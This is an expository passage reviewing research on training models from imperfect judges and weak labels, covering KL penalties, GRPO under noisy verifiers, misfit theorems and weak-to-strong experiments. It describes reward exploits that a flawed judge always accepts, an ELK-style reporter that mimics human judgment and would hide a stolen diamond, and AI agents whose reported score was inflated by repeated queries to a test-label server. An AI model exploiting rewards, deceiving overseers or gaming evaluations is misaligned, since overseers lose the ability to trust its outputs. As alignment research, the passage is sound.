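The penalty doesn't always prevent this kind of narrowing. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that it penalizes the policy for giving answers that the starting model rarely gives, but hardly at all for dropping answers that the starting model often gives. If a shortcut already makes up 10% of the starting model's answers, using it every time adds at most 2.3 nats of KL divergence. A mistaken reward therefore most easily reinforces shortcuts that the starting model already uses often.

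*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines policies too simple to represent the ideal distribution. In its experiments, each token depended only on the one before it. Across eight random starting models, training with a weak KL penalty made nearly all outputs valid but drastically reduced their variety. The trained policies were further from the ideal distribution than other policies the same model could have represented.

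Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training runs, including runs with rule-based rewards, succeeded without an explicit one. Stopping training early can have a similar effect to the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites evidence that, at the same distance from the starting model, an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward. The *Wasserstein* paper calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward, and argues for correcting the reward before optimizing it.

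## Theory: how a learner can become more accurate than its labels

The exact KL optimum takes the judge's scores as fixed and treats each prompt separately. Real training often differs on both counts, because the judge may score the same answer differently each time and a single network answers all the prompts. Under the right conditions, either difference can make a policy more accurate than its training labels.

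### Random errors under GRPO

Rad and colleagues show, in a few lines of algebra for a single prompt, that the sign of $J$ decides whether training helps. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer. The judge accepts right answers at the rate TPR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, drawing each verdict independently. It therefore accepts a share $q=(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}+p\,\mathrm{FPR}$ of all answers, and its verdicts have standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

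GRPO's rescaling then gives a right answer an average adjusted reward of $(\mathrm{TPR}-q)/\sigma$ and a wrong answer an average of $(\mathrm{FPR}-q)/\sigma$. The $q$ cancels in the difference, which is $J/\sigma$.

Now write $p$ in terms of its log odds, $z=\log(p/(1-p))$, which is the quantity that training adjusts. Reinforcing a wrong answer pushes $z$ up by $1-p$ times its adjusted reward, and reinforcing a right answer pushes it down by $p$ times its adjusted reward. Averaging over the answers that the policy samples gives a push of $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so with a learning rate of $\eta$

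$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer keeps falling toward zero, however bad the judge is. If $J$ is below zero, that probability rises toward one. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate," meaning that when $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast training proceeds but not where it ends.

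An inaccurate judge can make training much slower. If a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.2, and when half the policy's answers are wrong, training is about five times slower than with a perfect judge. The speed also depends on which errors the judge makes. If it sometimes rejects right answers, the policy's remaining errors eventually shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. If it accepts every right answer, they shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$, because nearly all the rewards become equal as the policy improves, so $\sigma$ gets very small and dividing by it makes the updates larger.

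The result holds only if the policy gives a right answer at least occasionally, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce. It also requires that there be no KL penalty, since with one the end point depends on the size of $J$. Most importantly, the errors must be random, with every wrong answer equally likely to be marked correct. Rad and colleagues' runs with planted errors lasted only 1,410 steps, which is too short to test where training would end up.

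### One round of filtering and many

Filtering shows why this condition is important. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and we keep only those accepted by the judge above, which has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.5. Then 58% of the kept answers are right. We can train the policy to imitate those answers, sample new ones and filter again. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. After ten rounds the odds are about 29 to 1, so 97% of the answers are right.

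The extra accuracy comes from using more verdicts. Ten rounds of filtering give the same result as keeping only the answers for which ten independent verdicts are all favorable, and anyone who could get that many verdicts on each answer could identify good answers quite reliably without training anything. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists this kind of noise reduction first among five ways a model trained on human answers can outperform the people who gave them.

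If the judge's verdict on a given answer never changes, as is true of most unit tests, the first round still takes accuracy to 58%. After that, the policy produces only answers the judge accepts, so further filtering removes nothing and accuracy stays at 58%.

Most real judges are somewhere in between, and each answer has its own chance of being accepted. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by that chance, so repeated filtering converges on the answers the judge is most likely to accept. Rad and colleagues' model is the special case in which all right answers share one chance of acceptance and all wrong answers share a lower one.

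A single exception can reverse the result. In the example below, the judge accepts right answers 80% of the time and ordinary wrong answers 20% of the time. But 1% of the starting model's answers are exploits, which are wrong answers that the judge always accepts.

| Rounds of filtering | Right | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | J on the current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.58 |
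| 2 | 91.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.4% | 4.6% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 84.3% | 0.0% | 15.7% | −0.20 |
| 20 | 36.6% | 0.0% | 63.4% | −0.20 |
| 30 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% | −0.20 |

A developer who measured $J$ before training would get 0.58, and accuracy would rise for four rounds. By then few ordinary mistakes remain, most of the errors left come from the exploit, and $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error rates may drift as the policy changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

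### Judges that repeat their mistakes

The errors of real judges are not purely random, because some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If each judge accepted wrong answers half the time, independently of the others, only 14% would fool that many.

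This limits how much a developer can gain by asking the judge again. If every call repeats the first verdict, a majority vote over many calls gives the same result as one call. If the calls vary, the vote settles on whatever most of them conclude, which can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the judge accepts each right answer 80% of the time. Half of the wrong answers are convincing. The judge accepts each of those 60% of the time and never accepts the other wrong answers. With one call per answer, 73% of the accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over very many calls, the judge accepts every right answer and every convincing wrong one, and the share falls to 67%.

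Iyengar proves that, when a developer draws very many samples, voting makes the accepted answers more accurate only if it raises the true positive rate by a larger factor than the false positive rate. With real judges, voting failed this condition on MATH-500 but met it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### The limit on best-of-n selection

A developer can also use a judge without training, by drawing $n$ answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$n$ selection. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how accurate it becomes when the judge gives each answer a fixed score. If the share of right answers is $a$ before selection, then as $n$ grows accuracy approaches

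$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-a)},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the judge's ROC curve at the origin, the corner where the judge accepts almost nothing. The slope measures how much more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. With a slope of 4 and a starting accuracy of 20%, selection reaches 50%, however many samples the developer draws. Accuracy can approach 100% only if the slope is infinite, which happens, for example, when some right answers score higher than every wrong one.

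Neither the AUC nor $J$ determines this limit. A judge that is good at rejecting obvious mistakes can have a high AUC and still rank a few wrong answers highest.

Small experiments do not reveal the limit either. Accuracy when selecting among a few samples depends on the other end of the ROC curve, where the judge rejects only the worst answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same small-scale results are compatible with a final accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot decline, but it could still end anywhere from the level already reached to 100%. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, judges that gave similar results with a few samples diverged as the number of samples grew.

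The gap between what a model can produce and what selection can find is sometimes large. Iyengar reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct makes many attempts at each problem from the MATH benchmark, at least one attempt is right for 98% of the problems, but choosing the most common answer solves only about 43%.

Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold gets stricter, rejection sampling approaches the same limit. The KL-penalized optimum does too as $\beta$ goes to zero. So for a single prompt with fixed scores, neither more samples nor more optimization corrects for the judge's mistakes. To correct for them, the policy has to learn something from other prompts.

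### Errors that the learner cannot represent

Suppose a labeler answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives the same answer if asked again. A learner must choose between the true rule and a false one that disagrees with it on half the questions, and the labeler's mistakes are unrelated to either rule. If the learner sees 100 labeled questions and the rules disagree on 50 of them, the false rule fits the labels at least as well as the true one only about 0.2% of the time. A learner that picks the rule that fits better will therefore almost always be perfectly accurate, even though 30% of the labels are wrong.

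This works because neither rule can reproduce the labeler's mistakes. If the learner could also choose a rule that predicted the labeler's answers exactly, that rule would fit all 100 labels and the learner would pick it.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The theorem is meant to explain why GPT-4 became more accurate than its labels when OpenAI researchers trained it on the output of a model like GPT-2. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*, with the weaker model as the teacher and the stronger one as the student.

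Charikar and colleagues consider a student that predicts numbers. Out of all the functions it could learn, it picks the one with the smallest mean squared difference from the labels. They call that remaining difference the *misfit*. If the student could in principle learn the truth, then

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{labels' error}-\text{misfit}.$$

The proof uses an inequality version of Pythagoras' theorem. The truth, the labels and the student's function can be treated as three points, with the squared distance between two points equal to their mean squared difference. The student's point is the closest one to the labels within the set of functions it can learn, and the truth is also in that set. Moving a little way from the student's point toward the truth therefore can't bring it closer to the labels. This means the angle at the student's point is at least 90 degrees, so the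 squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the squared distance from the labels to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

For example, suppose the truth is $y=2x$ and the student can learn any straight line.

| x | Truth | Label | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −3 | −5 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

The best line through the labels is $y=2x+1$. The labels have a mean squared error of 5, the misfit is 4, and the student's error is 1. The labeler overestimated everything by 1, and its labels also zigzagged around that offset, too high at the ends and too low in the middle. The student can't reproduce the zigzag with a straight line, but it can be 1 too high everywhere, so it copies that mistake in full.

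A more accurate labeler can therefore be a worse teacher. Someone who overestimated every value by 1.5 would have a squared error of 2.25, less than half as much, but the student would learn all of it. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that when several weak teachers are available, weighting them by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weighting. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the teachers' error.

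The theorem needs three assumptions. The student must be able to represent the truth, though if it can only approximate the truth, the result still holds with an extra error term. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. The set is convex when developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but usually not when they train the whole network. Finally, error must be measured as squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the theorem to other measures of error used for classification, still assuming convexity.

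*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the truth, but its inequality has a remainder term that can cancel the gain. The remainder vanishes when the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to that student, given the randomness in the teacher's own training. In one regression example, a large enough student achieves this. So this student also gains by averaging out noise, but averaging does not remove mistakes that all of those teachers would make.

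Large language models are a problem for these results because a big enough network trained for long enough can usually fit any set of labels, including the mistakes, which reduces both the misfit and the guaranteed gain to zero.

### Correcting labels through similar examples

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a different reason why a student might not copy its teacher's mistakes. Their example is a teacher that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing about the unlabeled reviews. A student that uses the meaning of whole sentences has a harder time copying it, because a review that mentions an "incredible" waste of time reads much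 like many reviews the teacher correctly labeled negative.

Lang and colleagues call two texts neighbors if one could be a paraphrase of the other. They assume that most of the mislabeled texts have correctly labeled neighbors and that the student usually treats neighbors alike. To reproduce a wrong label, the student would then have to get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong as well, which would raise its training error. So the student that fits the labels best corrects some of them, which they call *pseudolabel correction*.

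The bound is simplest for a student that always treats neighbors alike. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on reviews of one class. Let $c$ measure how well neighbors connect the two groups: any large enough set containing a share $s$ of the correctly labeled reviews has neighbors that make up more than a share $cs$ of the mislabeled ones. Then

$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with the teacher}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

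For this to guarantee that the student beats the teacher, the student must disagree with the teacher on fewer than $1.5\,c\,\alpha$ of the reviews.

Lang and colleagues estimated these quantities on real movie reviews, using language models to generate the paraphrases. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and $c$ was about 0.85, so the student could disagree with the teacher on up to 14% of them. It disagreed on 12%, and its true error was only 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and $c$ was about 0.50, so the limit was 25%. The student disagreed on 29%, and its true error was 35%, slightly worse than the teacher's. The theory correctly predicted where correction would happen, though this is a single small dataset.

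A similar argument covers texts the teacher never labeled. If these have enough neighbors among the labeled texts, the student's answers carry over to them, which Lang and colleagues call *coverage expansion*. On unlabeled reviews, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is probably the part of the theory closest to what people hope for from preference fine-tuning, which is that the judge handles the prompts it can and the policy extends what it learned to the rest. But the two kinds of prompt have to be connected in a way the policy recognizes.

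### What stops a large model from copying its teacher

Researchers have recently studied, in theory, what prevents a student from fitting its teacher's mistakes when it has the capacity to do so. One answer is to stop training early. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a simple image-like task with easy and hard features. In pictures of dogs, for instance, the face might be easy to learn and the tail hard. Their teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy features, so it guesses at random when an example has only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both.

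When an example shows both the face and the tail, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from it what a dog's tail looks like. The student can then recognize a dog by the tail alone, even where the teacher's label is wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. When they kept training until the student matched all the labels, its test error rose back to about the teacher's level. The mechanism also needs enough examples with both kinds of feature, because the student learns the new feature from them.

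A limited supply of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) considers linear models in which the student has no advantage over the teacher, because both have the same capacity and training rule and train to convergence without regularization (a penalty on complicated solutions). The student can still become more accurate than the teacher, but only if the number of teacher-labeled examples falls in an intermediate range. With too few examples it doesn't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the teacher's errors. If the student is larger than the teacher, its size can be the limiting factor instead, and more labels then help.

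Zeinalpour and Najafi also review others' work in which the student outperforms the teacher because it is more strongly regularized. They cite experiments on language models in which adding more teacher-labeled data eventually removed the student's advantage. According to Li and Cai's survey of the theory, a student tends to inherit the teacher's errors on features that both use and to reduce the teacher's errors on other features.

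These theorems are about students that imitate labels, often in linear models, so I am cautious about applying them directly to reinforcement learning on language models.

 

Still, a KL penalty and a limited number of training steps could plausibly have a similar effect by stopping the policy before it learns the judge's less obvious mistakes.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic. In their model, a strong model can already answer in several different ways but uses them in the wrong proportions. Weak labels indicate the right proportions but are biased, so training on them leaves an error that no amount of data removes. A popular alternative is to show the strong model some weakly labeled examples and have it write better labels itself. This also leaves an error, because the model infers the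 intended way of answering imperfectly and some of the new labels follow the wrong one. The information needed to find the right answer is available in their setting, and Somerstep and colleagues construct a procedure that would do so with unlimited data, but they describe it as idealized and perhaps impractical.

### Two worlds with the same data

In other settings the information isn't there. Li and Cai give an example with three fair coins, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The student must predict a number that depends on the coins, but can use only $u$ and $z$. Teacher 1 predicts $2u+z+v$ and teacher 2 predicts $-2u+z-v$. In world A the truth is $\tfrac12u+v$, and in world B it is the negative of that, $-\tfrac12u-v$.

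| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training a student on teacher 1 does harm in world A and helps in world B, and the reverse is true for teacher 2. The best mixture of labels gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 and teacher 2 a weight of 3/8 in world A, and these weights are swapped in world B. But the coins, both teachers' predictions and both trained students are identical in the two worlds. A developer without true labels therefore could not tell which world they were in, even with unlimited data and as many trained students as they liked.

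Comparing the teachers with each other doesn't help, because their disagreements contain no information about errors they share. In Moya and colleagues' result about accepted errors, too, two situations produce identical records but call for different decisions.

A developer doesn't need many true labels to choose the weights here, because the only number to estimate is the correlation between the truth and $u$. With more teachers, the number of unknowns is at most one less than the number of teachers, however complex the student is. Li and Cai prove that the number of true labels needed depends on these unknowns and not on the size of the student's representation. This is encouraging for tasks where true labels are expensive, but someone must still be able to produce them.

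### The honest reporter and the human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the lens. Nobody could tell from the footage that the diamond was gone, but the predictor might well represent this internally.

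The developers want to use the information in the predictor's internal state, so they add a *reporter*, a model that reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two different reporters would do well in this training: one that translates the predictor's information into an honest answer, and one that answers as a person watching the footage would. The two agree wherever people judge correctly and differ where people would be fooled, which is where the developers most need the reporter.

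If the training labels contain any mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the honest reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes. In terms of the misfit theorem, a model that can predict its labeler can represent every error the labeler makes, so nothing forces it to leave any out. More labels from the same people don't help, since the simulator fits those too. Li and Cai's remedy of a few true labels would work only with labels for cases where people are fooled, and by assumption no one can supply those.

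What the reporter learns then depends on which of the two is easier for training to find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider favoring simpler or faster reporters, among other ideas, and for each they describe a possible situation where training would still produce the simulator. These worst cases don't show that the simulator is likely in practice. If the predictor already clearly represents whether the diamond is there, the honest reporter might be much easier to learn than a detailed model of human judgment.

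Cunningham's essay gives a more ordinary example of the same ambiguity. He imagines a language model trained on a large collection of astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model should answer as an astronomer would and miss the pattern. But it may follow the pattern and get the position right if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

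## Experiments in which a stronger model learns from weak labels

A capable model trained on flawed labels could learn the task or just imitate the labeler, and theory doesn't determine which. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced a simple test in which a small language model stands in for the fallible judge and a much larger model learns from its labels. The tasks have known answers, so the experimenters can check how many of the small model's mistakes the larger one copied.

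### The design and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, then had it label a fresh set of examples. This model is the weak labeler.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

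The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between labeler and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{labeler}}$$

If the labeler is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that just reproduces its labeler's answers scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on the true labels scores 1. The PGR is negative if the student is less accurate than its labeler.

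PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 70%, 70.5% and 71% also give 0.5. It also doesn't account for how well the student could do the task before any training, which matters a lot.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They converted 22 language datasets to yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

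| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Reinforcing the student's own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, above 40% when labeler and student are close in size | PGR falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
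| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | First training the student on the text of the answers |

Students beat their labelers in nearly every setting, which counts against the simplest version of the ceiling argument. But the gain was smallest in reward modeling, the task closest to preference fine-tuning. A reward model with a PGR of 10% closes only a tenth of the gap between its weak labeler and a strong model trained on ground-truth labels. Leike took the reward-modeling result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale.

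Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward modeling and the language tasks as an open question, but some of their other experiments suggest an explanation. On a sample of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well when shown five correctly labeled examples in a prompt as when fine-tuned on true labels. The models could evidently already do those tasks, and the labels only had to indicate which task was wanted. The preferences of ChatGPT's raters were probably harder to infer from pretraining, since they depended partly on OpenAI's instructions and the raters' tastes.

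Training the student to predict the text of the compared answers, with no information about which answer raters preferred, raised the PGR for reward modeling by about 10 to 20 points. This fits the idea that the student had not represented the relevant qualities clearly enough. However, people or stronger models may have written some of those answers, so the student could have learned something new from them.

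Copying the labeler's errors also explains some of the shortfall. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without true labels couldn't identify that moment, and stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest recovered only part of the gain on the language tasks.

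Larger students copied fewer of their labeler's errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This is roughly what the theorems predict if, as Li and Cai put it, a student filters out errors that it cannot easily represent. But Burns and colleagues warn that copying the supervisor may be much easier to avoid in their experiments than with human supervisors, because a large language model has had little practice predicting a small model's mistakes but has read an enormous amount of text by people, mistakes included.

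They also worry that the right answers were too easy to elicit, because the students had probably seen similar questions answered correctly in their pretraining data. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit. To check this, they ran one experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, provided the labels, and the students were vision models that had learned from images without labels. The students still became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require the student to have seen labeled answers before.

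Weak labels can also improve a model's internal representation more than its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier fitted to the large model's internal state with true labels was right 72% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first raised the classifier's accuracy to 78%, compared with 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The model fine-tuned only on weak labels gave noticeably less accurate answers than the classifier fitted to its internal state. Weak training therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from that state, though extracting them still required some true labels.

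### Combining the labels with the student's own opinion

If the student is often right where its labeler is wrong, training should let its predictions differ from the labels. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, including those that contradict the weak labels. With their smallest labeler and largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term helped much less when the models were close in size and sometimes reduced performance.

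*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2026, reported much larger gains on human preferences. The labeler was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000 in computing costs, the agents had a method with a PGR of 0.97.

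One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence to weigh against the student's prior opinion:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the answers. Convert its average preference into a probability.
2. Estimate how reliable the labeler is on different kinds of comparison. The estimate depends on the labeler's confidence, the student's confidence, how stable the student's preference is across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
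3. Combine the student's probability with the weak label by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions in place of the old ones, and repeat.

Suppose the student gives an 80% chance that answer A is better, so the odds are 4 to 1, but the labeler picks B. If the labeler picks B in 60% of similar cases where B is better and in 40% of those where A is better, its choice divides the odds by 1.5. The corrected label still favors A, with a probability of 73%. If those rates are 90% and 10%, the labeler's choice divides the odds by 9, and the probability of A falls to 31%.

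The method estimates the labeler's reliability without true labels by finding the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable given the student's predictions. If the weak labels often contradict the student's confident predictions, the method estimates a high error rate for the labeler on those comparisons. This is sensible if the student is usually right, but if the student is confidently wrong, the method discards good labels. It also cannot correct a mistake that both models share.

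Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relies on the labels even less. It searches the student's internal states for a signal that reverses when the two answers swap places, as a judgment about which is better should. The search does not determine which end of the signal means "better", so the method chooses the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. Training then gives much more weight to examples where the label and the signal agree. A final stage, which uses no labels, makes small random changes to the student and moves toward those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.

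In both methods, the weak labels mainly help identify which of the student's existing judgments the task requires. Much of the information comes from the student, as it does from the starting model in the KL-penalized optimum. This is good evidence that a weak signal can elicit knowledge it doesn't contain, provided that knowledge is already accessible in the student.

The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated because the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that compared them with the true test labels and returned a PGR. The students never trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to choose among methods. A developer supervising a model on tasks that nobody can check would have no such server. A fairer test is to apply a finished method to new tasks, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the results for the two best methods.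 The first had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, where, according to Wen and colleagues, the student's untrained judgments were much weaker.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people found helpful. Accuracy improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the production answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. Anthropic calls label correction the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top methods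 and give its PGR as 0.78. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

I wouldn't read much into a single failed transfer, but it fits the pattern from 2023.

 

In both cases, results were poor where the student had no clear opinion of its own about which answer people would prefer.

### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to throw out the bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each weak label is right from the labeler's internal state as it finishes its answer. The network learns from a dataset with true labels and then filters labels on other datasets of the same kind. For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and worked well on five other question sets. About 98% of the labels it kept were right.

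The table gives the results for a labeler with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labeler | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% |

By the formula above, the filtered labels have a PGR of 1.00 and the random ones 0.97. But the student was already far more accurate than its labeler, so it would have a PGR of 0.78 without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's untrained accuracy. On that scale, the random labels recover 87% of the improvement that true labels give, and the filtered ones 101%. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the PGRs in other studies.

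Randomly chosen weak labels did surprisingly well on harder problems too. A labeler that solved only about 4% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, supplied the reference answers for GRPO on a separate set of competition problems. The student's accuracy on AIME rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly chosen labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with true ones. Much of the benefit evidently didn't depend on filtering the labels carefully.

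On chess puzzles, filtering mattered more. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 38.1% with random weak labels, 44.1% with trusted ones and 39.9% with true ones. Trusted labels can beat true ones because the filter also changes which puzzles the student trains on. When the experimenters kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak labels with true ones, the student reached 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the selection. The filter favored easier puzzles, but choosing equally easy puzzles without checking their labels didn't help a student of this size.

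The student can then label data for a larger model. Repeating this from the smallest model to the largest raised the final accuracy to 48.2%. But the success depended on the models. With OLMo models, the largest student reached 41.5% on trusted labels and 54.5% on true ones.

These results are impressive, but the student did not really outperform the best available signal. The filter learns from true labels what the labeler's internal state looks like when the labeler is right, so it provides a better signal than the labeler's answers alone. The earlier finding that a small probe could improve weak language-model judges is similar. The filter became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Developers would therefore still need true labels on tasks quite similar to the ones they cannot check.

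### When the data or the preferences change

In the standard design, the test questions resemble the training questions. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others. It used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with 8-billion-parameter students and much smaller labelers from the Llama and Qwen families.

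Some of their transfers went badly. A Qwen student trained on one harmlessness dataset gained 1.48 points over its labeler on new examples from that dataset but only 0.52 points on another. In three of the twelve combinations of model family and training dataset, plain training left the student less accurate than its labeler even on familiar data, by as much as 3 points. So the finding that students nearly always beat their labelers does not hold in every setting.

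The full results are more encouraging than the title suggests. With plain training, the student beat its labeler in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, tied in one and lost by 0.04 points in the other. Its average gain was about 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on familiar data. The student still fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling there, but Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. The other 5.2 points remained when the student trained on true labels from the original dataset, because people in different datasets had somewhat different preferences.

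The study also shows how misleading PGR can be when the gap between the labeler and the ceiling is small. In one case, a student gained only 0.45 points but had a PGR of 173%, because the ceiling was about a quarter of a point above the labeler. In another, the PGR was more than 1,500%.

Le and colleagues propose a penalty for moving the student's internal representation of the answers too far from its state before training. It plays a similar role to the KL penalty, but acts on the model's internal states instead of its answers. In one Llama experiment, the penalty raised the gain on familiar data from 1.7 to 3.6 points, and the gains on two unfamiliar datasets from 1.5 to 8.2 and from 4.8 to 7.9. Stopping training early gave part of the same benefit. Even with the penalty, one Qwen student was 2.6 points worse than its labeler on one of the unfamiliar datasets.

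A labeler may also rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, an image classifier may tell cows from camels partly by whether there is grass or sand behind them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the share of unusual examples, such as cows in a desert, in the labeler's training data and in the examples the student learned from. In a simplified model, they prove that with enough weak labels the student always beats its labeler if the two shares are the same. If the shares differ, the student's gain over its labeler tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and there may be no gain however many weak labels the student gets.

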